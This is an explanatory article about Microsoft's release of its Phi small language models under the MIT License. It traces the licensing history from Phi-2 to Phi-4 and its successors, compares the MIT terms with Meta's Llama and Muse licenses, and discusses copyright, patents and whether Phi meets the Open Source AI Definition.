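# Microsoft's MIT Licensing of the Phi Models

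## How Microsoft came to release Phi under the MIT License

Phi is a family of small language models that Microsoft has developed since 2023. Like any language model, a Phi model consists mostly of weights (also called parameters), the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machine, alter it by further training (fine-tuning) and share it without its maker's help. Many AI companies therefore keep their weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Others release "open weights", which the public can download under a license that sets out what people may do with them.

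The Phi models are available under the MIT License, a short software license that lets anyone use, change and sell the licensed material as long as copies keep the copyright and license notice. Programmers call licenses with such light conditions permissive. Microsoft first released Phi-2 under non-commercial terms and switched it to the MIT License weeks later. It did much the same with Phi-4 a year later.

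The Phi researchers wanted to find out how much a small model could do if its training text was good enough. They filtered their web text heavily and added synthetic data, which is training text that other AI models generate, whereas makers of language models usually gather as much web text as they can. Most Phi models have between 1 billion and 15 billion parameters and can run on a single graphics processor.

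### Phi-2 and the change of license

The series began in June 2023 with Phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter model for writing code. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft's mini LLM Phi-2 is now open source* (2023), the researchers trained it only on high-quality data, and it outperformed models up to ten times larger on benchmarks. Phi-1.5, which was the same size, followed a few months later with AI-generated texts added to the training data. In November Microsoft announced Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters.

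Microsoft posted the Phi-2 weights in December 2023 on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish and download open models. It uploaded a license file on 13 December and replaced it on 5 January 2024, in a commit labeled only "Upload 3 files" (Microsoft, 2023). The December license allowed only non-commercial research, so a company could study Phi-2 but could not build a product on it. The January file was the MIT License, as the programmer Willison (2024) noted the next day in *Microsoft Research relicense Phi-2 as MIT*. The file opened with "PhyAGI", apparently the research group's name for its project. An engineer changed that line to "Microsoft" in February, in a commit titled *Update LICENSE*.

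Hugging Face user trian immediately asked, in *Phi-2 license changed to MIT. Plans for Phi-1.5?*, whether Phi-1.5 would follow. A member of the Microsoft team replied that they were looking into it, but that the change needed internal approval and might take a while. The team wanted to keep everything unified, with the "same license and same code to ease the life of the community". By 25 January, another user had posted a screenshot of the Phi-1.5 page listing the MIT License.

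That reply is the most direct explanation on record from someone involved. The reason given is convenience for developers, who should not have to check several sets of terms when they work with several Phi models. The reply does not explain why Microsoft chose the MIT License in particular or who inside the company had to agree.

### From Phi-3 to Phi-4

When Microsoft released Phi-3 in April 2024, Phi became a product line as well as a research series. Microsoft made the first model, Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters), available on its own Azure cloud, Hugging Face, and Ollama, a service for running models on a personal computer. It promised versions with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters within weeks, and said Phi-2 had passed 2 million downloads. In its launch post, Microsoft called the new models "open" without naming a license, but it kept the MIT License for them and for Phi-3.5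 in August. By the end of the year, outside developers considered the MIT License the norm for the series.

Phi-4 did not meet that expectation for a few weeks. Microsoft presented the 14-billion-parameter model in December 2024 and offered it only through Azure AI Foundry, its cloud service for finding and running AI models. In *Phi-4 Beats Models Five Times Its Size*, the education company DeepLearning.AI described the Azure license as non-commercial and expected the weights on Hugging Face the next week. The Decoder, in *Microsoft releases full Phi-4 model with weights under MIT license* (2024), at first expected the Hugging Face release to have a research license too. Willison, the programmer who had noted the Phi-2 change, wrote in *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) on 15 December that the license was not yet clear and that he hoped for MIT. He also could not work out how to access the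 model on Azure.

Willison ran the model anyway, using his own tools. Users had already converted it to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers, and uploaded unofficial copies to Hugging Face. He downloaded one of these, a single 8.4-gigabyte file. Microsoft officially released the model on 8 January 2025. Microsoft Research's *Phi-4* (2025) confirms that the weights were then on both Hugging Face and Azure under the MIT License.

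So for about three weeks, anyone with a suitable computer could get Phi-4, but nobody had Microsoft's permission to use it commercially, and the uploaders could not grant it. The official release changed the legal position of people who wanted to build on the model, but had little effect on who could get the file. It is unclear why the release took until January. The internal approval that had delayed Phi-1.5 a year earlier may have played a part, but that is a guess.

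### The later Phi-4 models

Microsoft then extended Phi-4 in several directions. In February 2025 it released a model that handles speech and images as well as text, and a smaller one for text alone. Kowatek's *Microsoft's new Phi-4 AI models pack big performance in small packages* gives their sizes, and HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Empowering innovation* reproduces Microsoft's list of the places that offered them. On 30 April, Microsoft's *One year of Phi* (2025) marked the anniversary of Phi-3 by announcing three "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in written steps before they answer. That summer Microsoft released a faster version of the smallest of these for devices with little memory.

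Microsoft's official description page, *Phi-4-Reasoning-Vision-15B* (2026), lists the model's release date as 4 March 2026 and its license as MIT. According to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft open-sources multimodal reasoning model with 15B parameters* (2026), the researchers built the model by joining Phi-4-reasoning to SigLIP-2, an existing program that turns images into numbers a language model can process. Training took four days on 240 Nvidia B200 chips.

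| Model | Date | Parameters | License | Where published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-multimodal | February 2025 | 5.6 billion | MIT | Azure, Hugging Face, Nvidia's catalog |
| Phi-4-mini | February 2025 | 3.8 billion | MIT | Azure, Hugging Face, Nvidia's catalog |
| Phi-4-reasoning | April 2025 | 14 billion | MIT | Azure, Hugging Face |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | April 2025 | 14 billion | MIT | Azure, Hugging Face |
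| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | April 2025 | 3.8 billion | MIT | Azure, Hugging Face |
| Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning | July 2025 | 3.8 billion | MIT | Azure, Hugging Face, Nvidia's catalog |
| Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B | March 2026 | 15 billion | MIT | Azure, Hugging Face |

### What Microsoft kept back

The MIT License covers only what Microsoft publishes. The largest omission is the training data, though the company has described it at some length. For Phi-4, the researchers built 50 types of synthetic dataset, totaling about 400 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They took snippets from web pages, scientific papers, books and code, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite them as exercises, discussions and reasoning tasks. They also collected questions from websites and forums and generated several answers to each. They discarded a question as too easy if the answers all agreed, and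 as too hard or too vague if the answers had nothing in common.

An outside team could imitate this recipe but could not rebuild Phi-4 from it, because Microsoft has kept the datasets. Microsoft reports that the later safety training used both open-source and proprietary datasets, so an outside team could not fully reproduce that either. People disagree about whether a model released on these terms counts as open source.

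Much of the unpublished data came from another company's models. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models outperform larger models* reports that Microsoft fine-tuned Phi-4-reasoning on worked solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and DeepLearning.AI's *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own* describes the whole Phi family as distilled from GPT-4 and GPT-5. The MIT-licensed weights thus carry some of the abilities of models whose own weights were never released.

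Microsoft has also held back some base models. A base model has completed only the first and longest stage of training, before the developer teaches it to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. Researchers often prefer to start from a base model because it has fewer trained behaviors to undo. Microsoft released Phi-2 as a base model. It released Phi-3-mini in two variants, one for shorter texts and one for longer texts, both already trained to follow instructions. It also released only the finished version of the main Phi-4 model.

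Phi Silica is a 3.8-billion-parameter Phi model that Microsoft supplies as a component of Windows. It runs on Copilot+ PCs, a class of computers with a dedicated AI chip, and other companies' apps can use it there. Microsoft never released it on Hugging Face under the MIT License, as it did with other Phi models. Until late 2026, users could therefore run the Phi model that came with Windows but could not freely copy and adapt it.

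The MIT License applies to Phi's weights, so a developer can download them and run them at home without paying Microsoft or opening an account. A developer who sends requests to a copy on Microsoft's Azure servers is buying a cloud service, at Microsoft's prices and under the Azure contract, and the MIT License does not loosen that contract's terms. The license and the service terms are easy to confuse because Azure's catalog lists the model license. In the entry for Phi-2, Microsoft names MIT and adds separate rules for the use of its trademarks. The description pages that accompany the weights also contain a lot of advice on lawful and careful use, but in *Phi-4-mini-instruct*, the page for Phi-4-mini, Microsoft states that nothing on the page restricts or modifies the license.

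### Reasons given and reasons inferred

Apart from the engineer's remark about one license for all, Microsoft has mostly explained why it makes and publishes small models, and much less why it chose these terms. When it launched Phi-3, it spoke of giving customers more choice between quality and cost. Microsoft Research offered Phi-4 as a building block for AI features and as a way to speed up research on language models. Aneja, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report*, say the purpose of the 2026 model is to pass on practical lessons about building small models and to share the result. A restrictive research license would have served the research aims nearly as well. Of the stated aims, only providing building blocks for products calls for a license that permits commercial use.

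Microsoft later took a public position on open weights in general by signing an open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", with Meta, Nvidia, Hugging Face, Mistral and more than 20 others. The letter argues that the United States should be judged by whether it builds a strong open ecosystem, not by a single leading model. It also defends distillation as a legitimate way to build AI, a position that benefits Microsoft as the maker of Phi.

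The Decoder's *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts* interprets the letter as business strategy. Microsoft earns its money from cloud computing, Windows and Office. A wide choice of models on Azure keeps customers there, cheaper models improve Microsoft's margins, and a market with many suppliers stops any one AI laboratory from growing strong enough to threaten the rest of the business. The outlet's inference is plausible because every Phi model since Phi-3 has been on Azure from its first day, and Phi-4 was there before it was officially anywhere else. But the letter came more than two years after Microsoft relicensed Phi-2 in January 2024, so it is weak evidence of the company's motives at that time. An MIT-licensed model also seems poorly suited to keeping customers on Azure, since anyone may run it on a competitor's cloud.

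### November 2026: Aion Instruct and MAI Licensed Weights

In late 2026 Microsoft began to replace Phi in its own products. The Edge browser had used Phi-4-mini since 2025 for features such as summarizing and rewriting text on the user's computer. In *Expanding on-device AI in Microsoft Edge*, Microsoft (2026) acknowledged in June that the model's hardware requirements had limited the number of devices that could run it. It also introduced a preview of a smaller successor, Aion-1.0-Instruct, which can run without a graphics processor. Microsoft planned to release Aion-1.0-Instruct as open source on Hugging Face in July.

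Microsoft released Aion Instruct on 19 November. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model*, reports that the model has 2.3 billion parameters, carries the MIT License and replaces Phi-4-mini as Edge's built-in model. Local Model Watch, a Japanese site that tracks downloadable models, covered the release the same day in *「Aion-1.0-Instruct-2.3B」2.3Bのテキスト生成モデル* (2026). Phi-4-mini needed at least 5.5 gigabytes of video memory. Microsoft claims that the new model performs comparably on everyday web tasks, but warns that it can miss details, get facts wrong and struggle with long chains of reasoning.

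Windows is to follow. Al-Joundi (2026), in *Microsoft Aion Instruct*, set out the move from Phi Silica on 13 November, with test users first and general availability in late January 2027. The new model is smaller than Phi Silica but accepts inputs of 32,000 tokens, up from 3,500. Most developers need to do nothing, but those who had fine-tuned add-ons for Phi Silica will have to act. Microsoft has also added an invisible watermark to the model's text to meet some regions' rules on marking AI output. The switch replaces a model that Microsoft kept inside Windows with one that anybody can download under MIT. The Windows model may later differ from the downloadable one, since Faisal also mentions a further optimized version for Windows, paired with a content-moderation model, by the end of January.

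Microsoft's stronger models, called MAI, come from a separate division, Microsoft AI, and are offered on quite different terms. When it announced an earlier set of seven models in *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Microsoft AI promised developers that they could tune the weights themselves for the first time. On 17 November it released seven more, listed in *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026). By the division's own figures, one of them, MAI Code 2, reaches 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price.

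The same week, Microsoft introduced MAI Licensed Weights, an offer that lets a customer have an MAI model adapted to its own work and run the result in its own part of Azure. Microsoft does not publish the weights, according to Maldonado (2026) in *MAI Licensed Weights, los modelos de Microsoft en tu Azure*, and customers may run them only in Azure, according to Dobler (2026) in *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen*. Microsoft AI's *Don’t rent a generic model. Tune your own* directs interested firms to their Microsoft account team and initially limits the offer to what it calls Frontier Company engagements. The page names AT&T, Alaska Airlines and Toyota's software subsidiary Woven among the customers that have tuned MAI models. AT&T says its version of the smaller MAI Code 2 Flash outperforms GPT-6.1 Sol at standard 5G network analysis for a fiftieth of the cost.

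## What the MIT License allows and how Llama's license differs

A company needs a deal with Microsoft to get a tuned MAI model, but it can use a Phi model under the MIT License without one. That license is 171 words long, according to *The MIT License, Line by Line* (2016), a commentary for programmers. Meta's Llama Community License, for its open-weight Llama models, is several times longer and comes with a separate list of forbidden uses. Both licenses let most companies build and sell products without paying, but Meta's imposes duties that the MIT License does not.

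### The MIT License part by part

The MIT License opens with the copyright holder giving "any person obtaining a copy" permission, free of charge, to use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell the software. This wording comes from the standard text in SPDX's catalog of software licenses, under *MIT License*. The permission isn't limited by purpose, country or company size. It also doesn't depend on where the copy came from, so someone who receives Phi-4 on a friend's hard drive has the same permission as someone who downloads it from Microsoft's page.

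The one condition is that the copyright line and the text of the license must go with "all copies or substantial portions" of the software. For Phi, this means including a short text file. The condition applies only when somebody passes on a copy, so a company that runs Phi on its own servers and sells the answers doesn't have to display the notice. It is unclear what a "substantial portion" of a model would be, since fine-tuning can change every weight slightly. A cautious company keeps the notice anyway, because doing so takes almost no effort.

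According to a summary of the MIT License on Hugging Face, a company may distribute modified versions under different terms and without source code. A fine-tuned Phi can therefore become a closed commercial product, as long as it includes Microsoft's notice.

The rest of the license is a disclaimer. Microsoft supplies the model "as is", with no warranty that it works, suits a particular purpose or avoids infringing other people's rights, and accepts no liability for damages. If a product built on Phi gives a customer harmful advice, the company that sold it cannot use the license to recover its losses from Microsoft. That company also needs its own terms with its customers, because Microsoft's disclaimer does not protect it from their claims.

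### The Llama Community License

Meta issues a new version of its license with most Llama releases. Much like the MIT License, Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) grants a free, worldwide right to use, copy, change and distribute the models. Anyone who modifies a model owns the modifications. However, the right is "non-transferable", and Meta treats the license as a contract that a person accepts by clicking a button or using the model.

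The best-known condition applies to any company that, together with its affiliates, had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the version's release. Such a company has no rights under the license until Meta agrees, and Meta may refuse for any reason. For Llama 3.2, which Meta released on 25 September 2024, the relevant month was August 2024. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that the count includes users of all the company's products, even buyers of its hardware, whether or not those products contain Llama. The 700 million threshold also appears in Meta's *LLAMA 3.1 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* and *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT*, each time tied to that version's release date. A growing company could therefore use one version of Llama without asking Meta but need its permission for the next.

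Users must also follow an acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden uses that forms part of the contract. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* bans spam, fake reviews, impersonation and passing off the model's output as human work. It also requires developers to tell users about known dangers of their systems. Another ban concerns critical infrastructure. Meta gives the example of an electric company in Burlington, which may not use Llama to manage the grid but may use it for unrelated work.

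The regional limit is also in the use policy. For Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4, people who live in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there get no rights to multimodal models, which process images as well as text. An American company may still sell Europeans a product containing such a model, and its developers in a European office may work on it, but the company's European affiliates may not help develop or distribute it. Meta had said in July 2024 that it would keep its multimodal models out of the EU because European regulation was too unpredictable.

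Meta has relaxed its rule on training other models with Llama's outputs. The Llama 2 license, reproduced in AboutCode's license database, forbade using the model or its outputs to improve any large language model except Llama 2 and its derivatives. In the FAQ, Meta describes the Llama 2 and Llama 3 rule more broadly, as covering any other AI model, "LLM or otherwise". Since Llama 3.1, Meta has allowed such training if the developer credits Llama in the new model's name.

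| | MIT License (Phi) | Llama 3.2 Community License |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | Yes, including resale | Yes, for companies below the user threshold |
| 700 million monthly users | No threshold | Companies above it before the release date need Meta's permission |
| Acceptable use policy | None | Binding on every licensee |
| Naming and attribution | Copyright and license notice in copies | Copy of the license, a notice file and "Built with Llama"; some model names must start with "Llama" |
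| Training other models on outputs | No restriction | Yes, with "Llama" in the name of any model the developer distributes; not under Llama 2 or 3 |
| Regional limits | None | No rights to multimodal models for people and companies based in the EU |
| Termination | No clause | Meta may end the license after a breach, and the user must then delete the model |

### One company under both licenses

A small American software company building a product for law firms could start from Phi-4-mini or from one of the text-only Llama 3.2 models, which the regional limit doesn't cover.

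The company first fine-tunes the model on legal documents. Both licenses let it do this without notifying anyone. Llama's license also requires it to follow the acceptable use policy, even while it uses the model only internally.

Suppose a company builds a product on Phi and sells it under its own brand. If customers install the product on their own machines, the company must include Microsoft's notice. If they use it over the internet, the company has no obligation to Microsoft. With Llama, the company must provide a copy of the license and prominently display "Built with Llama" in either case, because Meta's terms cover services as well as copies. According to the FAQ's examples, the first few sentences of an "about" page are prominent enough, but a footnote at the end of a four-page article is not.

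A developer who uses Llama to fine-tune a model and then distributes that model or makes it available must put "Llama" at the start of the model's name. Read literally, this rule applies even if customers reach the model only through a product. The product itself can have any name, so the developer could sell "Acme Counsel" as long as the underlying model was called "Llama Acme".

Next, the company uses the product's answers to train a second model from scratch. The MIT License contains no rule about outputs, so a second model trained on Phi's answers can have any name and any license. Under Llama 3.2's license, the second model's name must again begin with "Llama", but only if the company distributes it. Meta explains that the model does not need the "Built with Llama" label because it may contain nothing of Llama itself. If the company had started from Llama 2, it could not have trained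 the second model on those answers unless that model was itself a version of Llama 2.

Finally, if a firm with a billion monthly users buys the company, nothing changes for Phi, because the buyer has the same permission as everyone else. For Llama, the outcome depends on dates and on the form of the deal. The license's user threshold applies as of the version's release date, so it does not stop a buyer that passed 700 million monthly users only after August 2024 from using Llama 3.2.

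If the buyer was already above the threshold in August 2024, the wording is open to dispute. The company could argue that it had no large affiliate on the release date and so kept its license. Meta could answer that the buyer is now an affiliate and that its user count was over the limit on that date. The company's position is strongest if it survives as a separate subsidiary. If the buyer absorbs it or buys only its assets, the license would have to pass to the buyer, but it is non-transferable. A careful buyer would ask Meta for permission before closing the deal.

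The law firms that use the product are not affected either way, because Llama's user threshold does not apply to customers who receive the model inside a finished product, however large they are.

### Meta's reasons and the objections

Meta describes its terms as a "bespoke commercial license" that balances open access against protection from misuse, and says it wants to encourage research and business while releasing AI responsibly. This reasonably explains the acceptable use policy but not the user threshold. A company with 700 million users is no more likely than a small one to produce spam or fake reviews, and is probably easier to hold to account.

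Competition explains the threshold better. When Meta introduced it with Llama 2, Fortune (2023) interpreted it as a way to lock out rivals, and mentioned TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Fortune contrasted the clause with the announcement in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, praised open source for enabling more developers to build with new technology. The two are compatible, because Meta could gain from thousands of developers using and improving Llama and still not want to give a costly model to the few companies that compete with it for users.

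Developers have also objected to the inconvenience of bespoke licenses. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026), the programmer who followed the Phi relicensing, welcomed a Meta model with standard terms and referred to the "janky Llama licenses of old." A developer who combines several models under bespoke licenses has to read each license and check whether its obligations are compatible with the others'. Microsoft's engineer gave much the same reason for wanting a single license across Phi.

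### The licenses on Meta's newest models

Meta has since moved on from Llama to the Muse family, and its license terms now vary by model. In August 2026 it released the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026) lists the license as Apache 2.0, a standard permissive license that is longer than MIT and more explicit about patents. *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) reports that Amanda Brock, head of the industry body OpenUK, welcomed the absence of commercial restrictions. Meta's terms for this model are about as generous as Microsoft's.

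Meta went back to custom terms for a much larger model in October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the model has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time, and announces a new Muse Model License with "limited commercial terms". Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reports that developers pay nothing to adapt the model or ship it inside their own software, but a company that sells it as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once the company's gross revenue passes $20 million in 12 months. Riley also reports that products must display "Built with Muse Spark Open" and that the license prohibits military and critical infrastructure uses.

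Under the Llama license, Meta excluded a handful of very large companies from any use of the model, whereas the Muse limit applies to cloud companies that sell access to the Muse model, many of them far smaller. Meta keeps a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Like Microsoft with Phi and MAI, Meta now gives away a small model on standard terms and keeps more control over its stronger ones.

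### Whether copyright covers the weights

The MIT License dates from the 1980s and was written for computer programs. It refers to "software and associated documentation files", and model weights are neither in the ordinary sense. This probably matters little for Phi. Microsoft put the license file next to the weights and names MIT on the models' pages, so it could hardly argue later that it meant to license something else.

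It is less clear whether model weights carry any copyright to license. American law protects original works by human authors, and in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) a federal appeals court confirmed that a machine cannot be the author. The main argument against protection is that an algorithm set the individual numbers in Phi-4, repeatedly adjusting them to reduce errors, and nobody at Microsoft chose them. The argument for protection is that people chose the training data, the model's design and the order of training, and copyright can protect a creative selection of material. Programmers also hold copyright in the machine code that a compiler produces from their programs, but a compiler translates something a person wrote, and it is doubtful whether training does anything similar.

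Doubt about whether weights can be copyrighted weakens Llama's restrictions much more than it weakens the permission for Phi. If weights have no copyright, Phi's users lose nothing, because they would not need Microsoft's permission. Microsoft would lose its means of enforcing the notice condition. Meta could still enforce the Llama license as a contract, but only against people who agreed to it. Someone who got the weights from an unofficial copy and never saw Meta's terms could argue that they never agreed to them, and Meta could not sue for copyright infringement instead.

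### Patents

A patent can cover a method of training or running a model even if copyright does not cover the weights. The MIT License does not mention patents, whereas under the Apache license, everyone who contributes to the work grants users a license to any of their patents that the contribution would otherwise infringe. A user who sues claiming that the work infringes a patent loses that license.

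The MIT License doesn't mention patents, which could worry a company that builds on Phi because Microsoft holds many. The risk from Microsoft itself seems small. The license permits people to "use" and "sell" the software, and a court would probably not let Microsoft give that permission and then sue someone for acting on it. Lawyers call this an implied license. Its limits are uncertain, especially if a company has changed the model heavily or combined it with other technology. Neither the MIT License nor the Apache License protects users against third parties' patents.

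Meta licenses its "intellectual property or other rights" in the Llama models, a phrase wide enough to include patents. A user who sues Meta or anyone else, claiming that Llama or its outputs infringe the user's rights, loses the license. Users must also cover Meta's costs if a third party brings a claim over their use of the model, a duty that Phi's users do not owe Microsoft.

### Training text from OpenAI's models

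Microsoft can license only the rights it has, and the MIT disclaimer gives users no assurance about the training data. Much of the training text for Phi-4 and Phi-4-reasoning came from OpenAI's models. The Phi researchers present this as a training method but do not discuss the rights involved.

When Microsoft trained these models, OpenAI's public terms gave customers whatever rights OpenAI had in the outputs but prohibited them from using the outputs to develop models that compete with OpenAI. A small language model for sale to businesses could well count as a competitor, so an ordinary customer who used the outputs to build Phi might have broken the contract. Microsoft, however, is a major investor in OpenAI and has its own rights to OpenAI's technology under an agreement that the two companies have not published in full. That agreement probably allows what Microsoft did, and there is no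 public sign that OpenAI has objected.

People who download Phi would be fairly safe even if Microsoft had broken its agreement with OpenAI. Downloading the models creates no contract with OpenAI, so OpenAI's complaint would be against Microsoft. OpenAI could in principle sue downloaders for copyright infringement, but machine-written text with no human author probably has no copyright in the United States.

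The web pages and books that GPT-4o rewrote are a more serious concern, because many of their authors have no agreement with Microsoft or OpenAI. If a court found that Phi's weights contain protected passages from those works, the MIT License would not give users permission to copy them. Meta disclaims the same risk for Llama, so the risk is no reason to prefer either model.

### Whether Microsoft could withdraw the license

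The MIT License has no end date and no termination clause, but it also lacks the word "irrevocable", which appears in the Apache license. Programmers have long argued over whether it can be revoked. Under American law, an owner can often revoke permission it gave for free, but usually not permission it gave in exchange for something.

Open licenses fit awkwardly into that scheme because nobody pays. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court recognized that people who give software away under open licenses can still gain economically, for example through reputation and outside improvements. Microsoft has gained in this way from Phi. Under the principle of estoppel, a court might also stop Microsoft from withdrawing permission after companies had spent money in reliance on it. The risk that Microsoft could revoke the license of a company that already ships a product with Phi is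 therefore very low, though not zero.

Microsoft can stop offering a Phi model or release the next version on stricter terms. It would struggle to keep new users from getting the old version, because the MIT License lets every existing user pass on copies and sublicense them. Llama's license lets Meta end a user's rights after a breach and demand that the user delete the model.

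## Whether MIT-licensed Phi models count as open source AI

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, has approved the MIT License. A program released under that license is open source if the developer also supplies the source code, but the license does much less to establish that a model is open source.

Programmers write and edit source code, and anyone who has it can see how a program works, change it and rebuild it. OpenForum Europe, in its *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, points out that AI models have no equivalent human-written form. Phi-4's behavior comes from its weights, its training data, and the code that processed the data and ran the training. A developer can change Phi-4 by fine-tuning the weights, but needs the data and the code to find out what it learned from or to rebuild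 it without a particular source.

### What the OSAID requires

In October 2024 OSI published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition (OSAID). It starts from four freedoms that also apply to software: to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. People can exercise them only if they have the "preferred form" for making modifications, which for machine learning has three parts:

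- **Data information.** The developer must describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. The description has to cover where all the data came from and how the developer selected, labeled and filtered it. It must also list every dataset that is public or that a third party offers, including for a fee.
- **Code.** The developer must publish the complete code for preparing the data and for training and running the system, under an OSI-approved license.
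- **Parameters.** The developer must release the weights on terms that OSI approves.

The OSAID's first two requirements also apply to weights released on their own, so a company cannot avoid them by calling its release "open source weights".

The definition does not require developers to publish all their training data. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, developers must share data that anyone may legally copy and pass on. If data can only be viewed or bought, they must say where to get it. If they cannot share data, such as medical records, they must describe it in detail so that a hospital, for example, could assemble a similar dataset from its own patients.

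### The 2024 validation exercise

Before finishing the definition, OSI asked volunteers to test its drafts on 13 systems whose makers called them open. The volunteers did most of the work in May 2024. For each component of a system, they looked for the license or other legal document and judged whether it let people use, study, modify and share that component.

Seo-Young Isabelle Hwang of Samsung was the only reviewer of Phi-2. Llama 2 had four reviewers, including two Meta employees, and LLM360, the group behind Amber and CrystalCoder, certified its own models.

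The Open Source Initiative reported these results:

| Result | Systems |
|---|---|
| Passed | Pythia (EleutherAI), OLMo (AI2), Amber and CrystalCoder (LLM360), T5 (Google) |
| Would pass with a different license | BLOOM (BigScience), StarCoder2 (BigCode), Falcon (TII) |
| Failed | Llama 2 (Meta), Grok (xAI), Phi-2 (Microsoft), Mixtral (Mistral) |

These verdicts are weak evidence because most volunteers could not find the documents they needed to finish their reviews. Joyce (2024), in *Initial Report on Definition Validation*, attributed this partly to the systems' makers not being involved and asked them to supply the missing information. OSI says the results "are not certifications of any kind" and that it will not certify individual systems.

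The organizers also expected Phi to fail. They were testing the definition as much as the models, and wanted to know whether it could still admit Pythia and exclude Grok, Phi and Llama without requiring the training dataset.

OSI's final report attributes the four failures to missing "required components" but does not specify which ones Phi-2 lacked. Microsoft had switched Phi-2's weights to the MIT license in January 2024, months before the review, so the missing components must have been code or data information. Mixtral, which also had a permissive license, failed because Mistral had not released its data-processing code under an approved license, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition* update of 10 June 2024. Microsoft had not released the code that filtered Phi-2's data either, so Phi-2 probably failed for the same reason.

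### Phi-2's transparency scores

Stanford University's *2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* describes in more detail what Microsoft disclosed about Phi-2. For the index, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked 19 developers to report on 100 yes-or-no indicators for their main model, and 14 did so. Two researchers independently scored each answer, and the companies could contest the results.

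In the *May 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), Phi-2 scored 62 out of 100, the fifth-highest total, compared with 60 for Llama 2 and an average of 58. On the ten indicators about training data, Phi-2 and Llama 2 each scored four, slightly above the average of 3.4.

In Stanford CRFM's *Microsoft* (2024), Microsoft earned its four points for data by disclosing the amount of data, its sources, how it chose them and its use of synthetic text. It named two public web collections, Falcon RefinedWeb and SlimPajama, and said that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had written the synthetic text. It earned no points on how it curated the data or filtered out harmful material, or on the data's copyright status, licenses, creators and personal information. It also scored zero out of two for outside access to the data.

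An outside team could therefore have downloaded the two web collections, but could not have repeated Microsoft's filtering or obtained the same synthetic text. That falls short of the OSAID's data requirement, although the Stanford researchers were not applying the OSAID.

Phi-2's total makes Microsoft look somewhat better than it should. Microsoft earned six points by stating that the data work involved no human labor, which satisfied the questions about wages and labor protections. Five more came from the MIT License. Phi-2 earned a point even for its procedure for appealing against enforcement, because the license restricts neither users nor uses and so leaves nothing to enforce.

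### Phi-4 under the same test

Phi-4 came out after the validation exercise. In *What does Phi-4 tell us about Open Source licenses?*, Kornilova compared it with the OSAID and concluded that the MIT License made it open source software but not necessarily open source AI. Kornilova found that Microsoft had not fully defined the "high-quality educational content" on which it trained Phi-4 or released the code that produced that content. Microsoft also gave few details of the data it used after the main training stage to align Phi-4 with human preferences and reduce unwanted content, although this data strongly affects how the finished model behaves.

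The European Open Source AI Index's later assessment, *Phi* (2026), covers Phi-4 and Phi-4-reasoning. It lists open weights and an approved license, but no datasets and no training or evaluation code. It also calls Microsoft's account of the data "very generic claims", which is too harsh, because the Phi-4 technical report explains a lot about how Microsoft made and filtered the synthetic text. But a skilled person would still have to guess at the prompts, the filters and much of the source material.

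| OSAID requirement | Phi-4 |
|---|---|
| Weights on approved terms | Met: MIT License |
| Code for running the model | Met: standard open source libraries run it |
| Code for training and data processing | Not published |
| Description of all training data | Partial: methods described, many details missing |
| List of all public and purchasable datasets | No complete list |

Phi-4 fails the OSAID on code alone, however generously one judges the data description. Microsoft could close that gap without releasing any data.

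Models that other people build from Phi also fall short of the Open Source Initiative (OSI) standard. OSI's *Open Source AI Definition* update of 3 June 2024 reports that Stefano Maffulli, then its executive director, said during the drafting that derivatives of AI that is not open source cannot be open source either. A developer who publishes all the data and code for a fine-tuned Phi may sell it freely but, by OSI's standard, may not call it open source AI. OSI's update a week later reports that Tarek Ziadé, who had fine-tuned a small image-description model for the Firefox browser, argued instead that open and well-documented fine-tuning made the result open source, even though he could not trace all the data behind the original models.

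### The dispute over training data

Some open source companies set a lower bar than OSI. In Red Hat's *Open source AI*, the company's chief technology officer, Chris Wright, sets the minimum at weights under an open source license combined with open source software components. He argues mainly that most developers improve a model by fine-tuning its weights, without touching the original training data. He also considers the data too large, and too indirectly connected to any particular behavior, to be the form in which people would choose to modify the model. Richard Fontana, an open source lawyer, sees a consensus that openly licensed weights are the least anyone should accept, according to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*. Phi-4's MIT-licensed weights would meet this minimum.

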